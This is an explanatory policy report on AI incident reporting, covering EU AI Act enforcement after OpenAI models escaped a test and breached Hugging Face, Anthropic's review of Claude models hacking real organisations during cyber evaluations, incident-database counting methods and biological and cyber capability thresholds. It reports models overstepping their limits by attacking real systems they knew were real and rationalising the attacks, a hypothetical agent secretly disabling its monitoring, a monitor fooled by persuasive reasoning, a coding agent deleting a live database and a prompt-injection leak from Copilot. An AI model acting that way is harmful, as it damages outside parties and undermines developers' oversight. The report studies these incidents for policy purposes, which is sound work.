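European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them privately before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had found similar intrusions by its own models. Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, although it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to.

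In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient and had sent them requests for information, as Bot Mutiny relays. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October, without naming the companies, that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

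The AI Office had started using its new powers in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. It also distinguishes the requests about safety and security from another set about copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies. That figure therefore does not show how many companies the office has questioned about escaped agents. Hardwareluxx notes that the legal form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic is not public.

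The AI Office can make a request of this kind, and investigate how OpenAI contained its models, without first deciding whether the breach was a serious incident that the company had to report. The Commission may ask a provider for any information it needs to check compliance with Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, as well as to report serious incidents. A provider that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

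### Whether the AI Act follows an escaped model

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official considered the Hugging Face breach such a case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reported that the breach affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

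Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, disagrees. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews. He thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. The ordinary meaning of the words supports him, because companies place products on the market on purpose, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models away from the internet.

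The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. This argument would reach further than the official's argument about escapes, because it might also cover an agent at OpenAI that damaged the company's own systems without ever leaving them. It would also leave much less of the exemption, since developers can hardly test a model without using it.

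The exception for real-world testing could also apply, because OpenAI's test reached the real world, but "testing" in real-world conditions suggests that somebody chose those conditions, and nobody at OpenAI did. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues from the law's purpose instead. He told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

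Uuk's argument is the most persuasive of these on policy, because the reason for exempting tests no longer applies once a test harms outsiders, but it is less persuasive as a reading of the Act's text. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He thought a broad reading of the exemption would require updating the law.

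The official's test would also make coverage depend on luck. An escaped agent would bring its developer under the Act if it attacked a company with European customers but not if it attacked a purely American one, even if the developer's mistake and the model's behaviour were identical.

| Event | California | EU, if all testing before release is exempt | EU, on the official's view |
|---|---|---|---|
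| A model lies to its developer in a test designed to elicit lying | Not reportable | Exempt | Exempt |
| A model fakes its logs in a test of hacking skill | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Exempt | Exempt, unless the model escapes and affects the EU market |
| A model escapes from a test and causes a death in France | Reportable | Exempt | Reportable if the death counts as an effect on the EU market |
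| An agent that engineers use for daily work secretly disables its monitoring | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear, because this is neither testing nor release | Unclear, and not reportable without serious harm |

The agent case in the last row may become the most common of these as developers hand more of their work to their own models. Neither side of the European dispute has settled how the Act would treat it.

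### Anthropic's search through its own tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar events in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic grouped these six runs into three incidents because four had the same target.

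All six runs were exercises in which a model had to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the exercises.

The three incidents involved different models:

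- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

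Anthropic started the review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day and published its account on 30 July. The earliest intrusions dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything, so without the review the incidents might never have been discovered. No reporting deadline would have helped, because California's 15 days start only when a developer discovers an incident, and the law does not require developers to search old test records.

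The exceptions for testing affect these incidents much as they affect the Hugging Face breach. California's exception probably doesn't apply, because the exercises were designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. The incidents may still not count there, since nobody was injured and the models did not obviously deceive Anthropic. In the EU, the answer depends on whether the Act covers tests that go wrong. Anthropic did not name the organisations, so outsiders also cannot tell whether the intrusions affected the EU market.

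### An operational failure or a failure of the model

Anthropic described the incidents in July as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but added that the distinction was not perfectly sharp. A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Alignment means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developers intend.

There is a good case for this description. The open connection was a necessary cause, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The models were told to break into something, were falsely assured that everything around them was simulated, and had no list of permitted targets. A human contestant with the same briefing might also have attacked the wrong computer. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had defeated the barrier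 meant to contain them. The description also directs engineers to things they can fix at once, such as network settings, instructions and live monitoring.

But someone who knows only that there was an operational failure has no reason to ask what the models did once they had evidence that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system, but that never made it stop. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026. It also tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number that it needed to open an account.

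Anthropic reported these facts in the same document as the label, and admitted there that the behaviour of Mythos 5 fell short of ideal. But people repeat a label more widely than the details behind it, and a database or regulator that recorded only "misconfigured test" would have lost the evidence about the models.

The open connection also cannot explain why the models behaved differently. All three received the same false assurance, but only one stopped. Anthropic warned that these were isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison, so as of July the differences could have been due to chance.

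After running experiments, Anthropic largely withdrew the July description in a later assessment. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed, because they rested solely on Claude's own statements.

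Anthropic restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had presented the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but that decision may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most of the repeated runs. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, going ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

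The July search had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It used a simple scan to select 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

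Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a very low rate that depends on how often the models came across a real target as well as on what they did when they found one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the replication was a simulation. Even so, they are closer than the July figure to measuring how a model behaves when a test accidentally gives it a real target.

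The July description was partly right. Anthropic still finds that the models stayed within the tasks it had set and never tried to conceal evidence, and it does not consider what happened a new kind of misalignment. But both the setup and the models failed, and the label covered only one of these failures. Anthropic attributes this to the need to publish quickly. Publishing within a week did help the affected companies, but a provisional label would have served them equally well.

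The later findings could matter under California's law. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal workings weakly suggested that its statements about being in a simulation were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the incident because the reasoning was persuasive. A lawyer could argue that a model that misleads a monitor this way is using a deceptive technique against its developer. The evidence is probably too weak to support that argument, and it did not exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to report. If the incidents had qualified, the deadline would have been 8 August at the latest, and Anthropic was still finding missed transcripts that month. California lets a developer amend a report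 when it learns more, but only if it has already filed one.

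## How incident databases decide what is one incident

Anyone who counts incidents has to decide what to group together, as Anthropic did when it counted six break-ins as three incidents. The people who run public databases make such decisions for thousands of events, so their totals differ widely. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also held 5,312 hazards.

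### From a news article to a record

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. By the time of that count, they had sent in 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions are news articles, though some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents systematically.

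A human editor then checks the submission against the definition. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A crash involving an AI company's delivery van would fail this test, but a crash in which the van's driving software missed a stop sign would pass. The AI system need not be the only cause, and editors don't decide whether the allegation is true.

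An event that harmed nobody qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The misdirected $3 million transfer described earlier would qualify because a bank clerk stopped it. Editors would file the weapons filter's six-hour failure as an "issue", the database's category for hazards without an event, because nobody asked a weapons question during that time. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call the definition of an incident "eventy" and describe a backlog of submissions that did not meet it.

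The editor also has to decide whether the event is new. A second article about the same event, or an article about a later lawsuit over it, becomes another report under the existing incident. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database then had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). In both years there were about four reports per incident, so mistaking reports for incidents would overstate the number of incidents about fourfold.

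The OECD's monitor groups and classifies news reports automatically. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial-scale news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The monitor takes the clusters that concern AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label becomes the cluster's label. If two of three articles about an incident describe only a hazard, the monitor labels it a hazard. Between 10 and 30 entries a day remain (the OECD gives both figures). Another model writes the title and summary, labels the type and severity of harm, and compares the new entry with the ten most similar ones to check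 whether they belong together.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A lawsuit filed a year after a death may therefore become a second incident in the monitor, while the AI Incident Database would add it to the first incident as another report.

Editors compile the AIAAIC Repository by hand from public sources. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers a "sudden known or unknown event" that causes or could cause harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and lists controversies alongside incidents. A public dispute about a system may therefore have its own entry.

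| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required for an incident | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm, with hazards listed separately | Actual or potential harm |
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | News articles, collected automatically | Public sources, including submissions |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models | Human editors |
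| Unit of count | An event, with all reports about it | A cluster of news articles | An incident or controversy |
| Entries in the 2026 comparison | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | Not included |

### Why the OECD's total is six times larger

From the definitions alone, we would expect the opposite result, because only the AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident. If both had collected the same events and grouped them the same way, the AI Incident Database should have had at least as many incidents as the monitor. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in how they collect and group events.

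Mengesha and colleagues identify several differences in method but do not calculate how much each contributes. An automated search of the world's news finds articles that no volunteer submits. The four-day limit splits one event into several entries. The monitor's filters also let through articles that describe no particular event, such as pieces about a trend or a possible vulnerability.

One case study suggests that duplicates and general articles can greatly inflate a database's count. Researchers searched the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users, or had failed to discourage them. In the OECD's monitor, 85 entries from 2024 and 2025 matched, but only four distinct cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had only 14 matching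 entries, but eight of them were distinct cases, twice as many as in the OECD's monitor.

The numbers are small, and duplication is probably worse on this subject than on most because lawsuits have kept a few deaths in the news for a long time. The OECD's whole total should therefore not be reduced in the same proportion. But cleaning the data also changed the trend. The monitor's matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, while the distinct cases rose from one to three.

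### One faulty model, 40 deployments and 300 people

Even a database without duplicates needs a rule for what counts as one incident. Suppose 40 public agencies deploy one company's faulty model to check benefit claims, and it wrongly cuts off payments to 300 people. That is one incident if the database counts faults, 40 if it counts deployments and 300 if it counts people affected.

Suppose also that the database records 100 unrelated incidents every year, each with one fault, one deployment and one victim. The faulty model appears in the second year. By the third year, the company has repaired it at 30 agencies, but the model harms another 75 people at the other ten.

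| Unit of count | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New faults | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| Deployments that caused harm | 100 | 140 | 110 |
| People harmed | 100 | 400 | 175 |

Someone who sees only the count of faults will hardly notice anything unusual in the second year. In the third year, that count returns to normal as though the company had solved the problem, because the database had already recorded the fault. The count of people, by contrast, quadruples in the second year, and a reader could conclude that AI in general had become four times as harmful, although one company had made one mistake.

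An engineer who wants to know how many different things go wrong should count faults, while an official planning compensation should count people. The simplest way to serve both is to keep one entry per fault and record how many deployments and victims it involved, allowing "unknown" as an answer. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of unit among the field's open problems.

The existing databases mix these units. In the AI Incident Database, an event that involves the same system as another incident, with similar causes and harms, is a "variant" and can have its own entry. The 40 agencies might therefore get many entries if local journalists wrote about them one by one, or a single entry if one national newspaper covered them all. Atherton and McGregor also allow an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for the events within it, so the same harm can be counted twice.

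The amount of harm behind an entry varies even more. In the self-harm study, the number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of harmful conversations described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two broad entries accounted for almost all of the increase in conversations, one of them a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

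### Harms that accumulate or persist

Some harms don't divide naturally into separate incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten cases. The rules worked well for severe events with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. They worked less well for ongoing harms and harms that accumulated from many small events.

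Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single image might score two or three on their five-point severity scale, too low to trigger escalation. They escalated the case only because they had a rule to assess incidents with a common cause together. EU law already requires financial firms to do this with related computer failures, but the researchers found no working equivalent in the AI reporting rules of the EU or California. Their own result still involved some judgement. The images did not meet the scale's numerical descriptions of level four in any single category of harm, because the scale had no good measure of distress or lost dignity.

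Grouping helps less with psychological harm from chatbots, which Gomez and colleagues call a "standing condition", meaning a continuing harm across a large population with no clear start or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The AI Incident Database has one entry for this pattern, and that entry counts the same in the total as one wrongful arrest.

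OpenAI's estimate includes many people who would have been ill anyway, so it does not count only those whom ChatGPT has harmed. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the user would have been better off without ChatGPT. This makes the usual test of causation, which the AI Incident Database's editors also apply, almost impossible to use in individual cases.

A reporting rule written for events isn't useful for such a condition. If the condition always satisfies the rule, the reports never stop and officials learn to ignore them. If it never does, nobody has to report anything. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring against a tolerance level instead, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud losses every month and investigates when they exceed a preset limit.

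Chatbot developers would first have to agree on what to measure, since OpenAI's risk factors overlap with but differ from what Anthropic calls "disempowerment potential". They would then have to measure it continuously rather than publish occasional studies, and someone would have to set the limits. Suppose 70 in every 100,000 weekly users normally show signs of a crisis and the limit is 80. If the figure rose to 95 after a model update, the developer would have to report the rise, even though it could not name anyone the update had harmed.

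Setting a limit on the rate of bad responses rather than on their total number could change whether there is anything to report. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to 33% while their number rose by two thirds. A limit on the total might have been exceeded in 2025 even though the rate had improved.

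These estimates are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. OpenAI had measured bad responses in conversations it described as challenging, so the true rates may well be lower. But the same conflict could arise even with perfect data whenever use grows faster than safety improves, so a regulator would need both limits.

Tolerance levels also have a political weakness, because a high but steady rate of harm never exceeds a limit based on past experience. A fixed ceiling would help if the developer does not choose it. Gomez and colleagues warn that developers will in effect set their own baselines unless the definitions are agreed beforehand. Developers also hold most of the data, and the public databases contain too few cases to replace it. Even full access to that data would leave gaps. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international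 response?*, point out that intelligence services and journalists discovered some state-run influence campaigns that had produced no signal in any developer's systems.

### What the database figures can support

Incident databases are good evidence about kinds of failure. One well-documented case is enough to show that a coding agent can delete a live database, and a collection of cases can show an engineer several ways it happens. Mengesha and colleagues also use the databases to set a lower bound on the amount of harm. This is reasonable when most harms go unrecorded, but the bound is only as reliable as the allegations and the removal of duplicates.

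The databases cannot show how often AI systems fail. The number of entries may rise because systems have become more dangerous, more people use them or journalists have become more interested, and the total does not distinguish between these causes. Journalists also notice some harms much more readily than others. A story about an American chatbot saying something shocking may spread within hours. But if a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the victims may never learn why they were refused credit, and no record will exist.

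Comparisons between developers have the same problem and others. A company with ten times as many users will probably have more incidents even if its products are equally safe. A company that searches its old test runs for failures, as Anthropic did, will also appear worse than one that doesn't. Atherton and McGregor add that the number of incidents listed under a company's name depends on how the editors currently label incidents and may change when they tidy up old records.

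Labels also limit how researchers can study kinds of failure. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but that nobody has applied any one of them to every incident. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the reports, which covers more of the database but introduces the model's mistakes into the charts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. It does not treat that share as a rate of harm; a theme can lose coverage while the harm it concerns is growing.

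### What a registry of agent incidents records

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to explain how agents fail, which general databases were not designed to do. They collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and merged duplicates to leave 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Each record gives the type of system, how independently it was acting, what triggered the event, and whether the agent or a person relying on its output took the harmful step. If the source does not mention a detail, the registry marks it as unknown.

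The registry also separates real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data, but no customer is known to have been harmed. The registry includes both events but counts only the first as harm.

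This detail makes the registry useful for checking safety tests. In 92 of its records nobody had attacked the agent, and 87 of those involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the 92 records with InjecAgent, a collection of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every test case involves an attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for an agent that destroys data when nobody has attacked it.

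Real harm occurred in 184 of the registry's 487 records, or 38%, but this is not the chance that an agent failure will hurt someone. Security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the records, and only five of these involved real harm. Of the other 202, 179 did. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage would fall even if no agent became safer. Kumar and colleagues make this point themselves and reject using their data to rank companies. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected.

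Some of the registry's most useful fields are nearly empty. Public sources did not establish how much access the agent had to its tools in any of the 487 cases, and in 390 they gave no information about whether safeguards had worked. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need the exact version of the system, details of its tools, and logs of everything the agent read, wrote and did. They recommend that incident reports include logs with private information removed, and that developers give investigators the full logs on request. In the Copilot case, public accounts describe how the attack worked but not why the agent obeyed the hidden instructions.

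Developers may soon delete the logs that could explain an incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored users' inputs and Claude's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. If a newspaper first reports a failure three months after it happens, the relevant log may already be gone.

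## How the wording of a capability threshold selects the tests

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, whereas an incident database records only what has already gone wrong. Most thresholds are a sentence or two of ordinary prose, and a test result counts only if it bears on that wording. If a threshold mentions only beginners, for example, a test showing that a model gives excellent advice to a virology professor is of little use.

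### The six parts of a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A complete threshold of this kind specifies who the model helps, with what task, over what baseline, by how much, with what consequence, and whether the developer's safeguards are on.

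OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", so the obvious test is a trial in which such people attempt the work, some with the model and some without. A trial with experienced virologists is irrelevant to this threshold, even if the model doubles their speed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds also matches methods to people. It recommends trials with non-experts to test whether a model helps them fix failed laboratory procedures, and sessions with specialists to test whether the model can come up with ideas for a threat.

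The task described in a threshold matters as much as the person. OpenAI's threshold covers novices who "create" a threat, so a laboratory exercise in producing one is relevant, but an exercise in planning its release is not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, CB-1, for people who create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, so both exercises are relevant there.

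The baseline is what people could do without the model. Under OpenAI's wording, the control group should have the tools of 2021. A comparison with people using a rival's latest model is irrelevant because they are already well above that baseline. Suppose a beginner has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 10% with today's free models and 12% with a new one. The new model adds ten percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but only two compared with today's free models.

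The Frontier Model Forum explains why some developers use a fixed year as the baseline. If the baseline rises as other tools improve, each new model may seem to add little, even if together the models make dangerous work much easier. The Forum also warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible. The present is the better baseline for deciding whether holding back one model would prevent anything, and a fixed year is better for deciding whether society needs new defences. A fixed year is also harder to test against, because nobody can easily give a control group the internet of 2021.

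To estimate how much a model changes people's chances of success, researchers need a large enough trial. A demonstration in which one beginner succeeds with the model can't show this on its own, because she might have succeeded without it. The Forum notes that every threshold it examined describes the necessary help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which leaves each developer to judge how much is enough.

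The harm a threshold specifies can exclude whole classes of weapon. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. An expert assessment of how far a biological agent could spread is therefore relevant, but a test with a poison that could kill a roomful of people is not. OpenAI chose its categories by their potential for "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both figures are far above those in California's SB 53, so a danger the state considers catastrophic may be too small for a developer's threshold. Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and deals with the statute in separate documents.

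Finally, a threshold may describe the model with or without its safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its levels "absent mitigation measures", so the relevant test uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. How often the released version refuses has no bearing on the threshold, but it matters a great deal to the decision to release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also starts with tests before mitigation and considers refusals afterwards. It gives the example of accepting a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test of biological weapons questions, and 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards.

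Meta uses the same label for both stages, so someone who sees only the label cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has it behind safeguards. For example, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* puts that model within the "moderate or lower risk" threshold when Meta runs it in the Meta AI product, partly because of mitigations carried over from an earlier model.

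### Four developers' biological thresholds

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. The other three developers all revised theirs in the spring of 2026.

| Threshold | Who is helped | With what | Baseline | How much | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | "Novice" actors | Creating known threats | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance | Not stated in the threshold itself |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert | Developing a novel threat | Not stated in the threshold itself | "Enable" | "Highly dangerous" |
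| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Not stated | "Significantly help" | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | A novel weapon, from design to dissemination | Best AI models of 2023 | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | As bad as COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Set scenarios | No generative AI | Enough to add expected harm | "Severe scale" |
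| Meta High | Low-skill or high-skill groups, depending on the scenario | Any of its threat scenarios | No general-purpose AI | "Substantially contribute" | A catastrophic outcome |

Google DeepMind's threshold classifies people by their resources, whereas OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 classify them by their training. A trained virologist working alone in a garage has few resources but is not a novice, so a trial with such people would be relevant to Google DeepMind's threshold but not to OpenAI's High.

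The table leaves out a second route to OpenAI's Critical level. A model qualifies if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. The relevant test for this route is whether the model can run experiments by itself, not how well people work with it.

Meta's earlier framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The version that accompanied Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) bases them on whether the model could "substantially contribute" to one. It keeps the older phrase for one route to the Critical level, which applies when releasing a model could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk given how it plans to release the model.

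A threshold that requires a model to "uniquely" enable an attack is very demanding. In the ordinary sense of the word, a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if the attackers could have managed it some other way, even if that would have been much slower or less likely. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can say its own model is not unique. Under this wording, a search for alternative methods is relevant, and measuring how much the model helps is nearly irrelevant. That measurement matters again if the threshold says "substantially contribute" instead.

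### Cyber thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. Most of this wording describes what a model can do alone, so the relevant test is whether it can attack a defended network without help. A trial of whether beginners hack better with a chatbot provides little evidence about what the model can do alone.

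Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires that a model provide enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Uplift is how much a model improves people's chances of completing a harmful task, so a trial with human hackers is directly relevant. The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence for OpenAI's threshold than for Google DeepMind's, because no person directed each step. To apply Google DeepMind's wording to the breach, an assessor would also have to estimate how much more damage human attackers could do with such agents.

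OpenAI's Critical level covers zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The model has to develop them for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A developer cannot lawfully test this by breaking into power stations, so it has to infer the answer from simulations and less sensitive software. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a precautionary finding, based on internal tests and expert assessments, that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was about to release.

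Meta's framework starts with simple hacking puzzles, each with a single target and few defences, and sets a cut-off of 75% on "pass@10", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, the score is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰, so a model can reach the cut-off by succeeding in only about 13% of its attempts.

A model that scores at or above the cut-off in any category of puzzle is provisionally "high" until Meta has tried it on harder tasks. One of these is to break into a realistic company network without setting off any alarms, so an attack that set off an alarm wouldn't count, even if it reached the same files. Meta's scenarios also compare the cost and time of an attack with what was feasible without frontier AI, so a test that recorded only whether the model succeeded wouldn't be enough.

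Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic still tests how well its models can hack, as the break-ins described earlier show.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Let *p*₀ be a person's chance of completing a harmful task without the model, and *p*₁ the chance with it. Uplift can mean the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀, and the two often rank models differently. A model that raises the chance from 40% to 50% adds ten percentage points, with a ratio of 1.25. One that raises it from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000 adds 0.002 percentage points, with a ratio of three.

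None of the four developers says which measure its biological thresholds use. "Significantly help" could mean either. Google DeepMind's wording points to the difference, because additional expected harm is roughly

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*,

where *N* is the number of people who try and *H* is the harm from one success. Suppose 1,000 people try and the model raises their chances from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. The expected number of extra attacks is 0.02. If one attack would kill a million people, that is still 20,000 expected deaths. Yet a trial could detect such a small change only with an enormous number of participants, so a model could cross this threshold because of an effect that no feasible trial would find.

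"Uniquely enable" is the special case in which *p*₀ is zero or nearly zero. The ratio is then infinite or meaningless, and all that matters is whether *p*₁ is above zero.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of how language models affect novices' performance on laboratory tasks that require biology skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. They randomly divided 153 people into two groups. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had the internet but no language model. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

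Among novices with access to language models, 5.2% completed the full sequence, compared with 6.6% of the control group, a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a ratio of 0.79. If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent only four and five people, respectively, and one more success in the language model group would have closed the gap.

A rough 95% interval from those counts runs from −9 to +6 points for the difference, and from 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the models helped novices finish, but it doesn't rule out that they more than doubled their chance of doing so.

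After seeing the data, the researchers estimated the effect on a typical single task. People with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as those without one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a lower chance of success. This estimate also deserves less weight than the planned analysis, because people who choose an analysis after seeing the data can choose one that shows an effect, even without meaning to.

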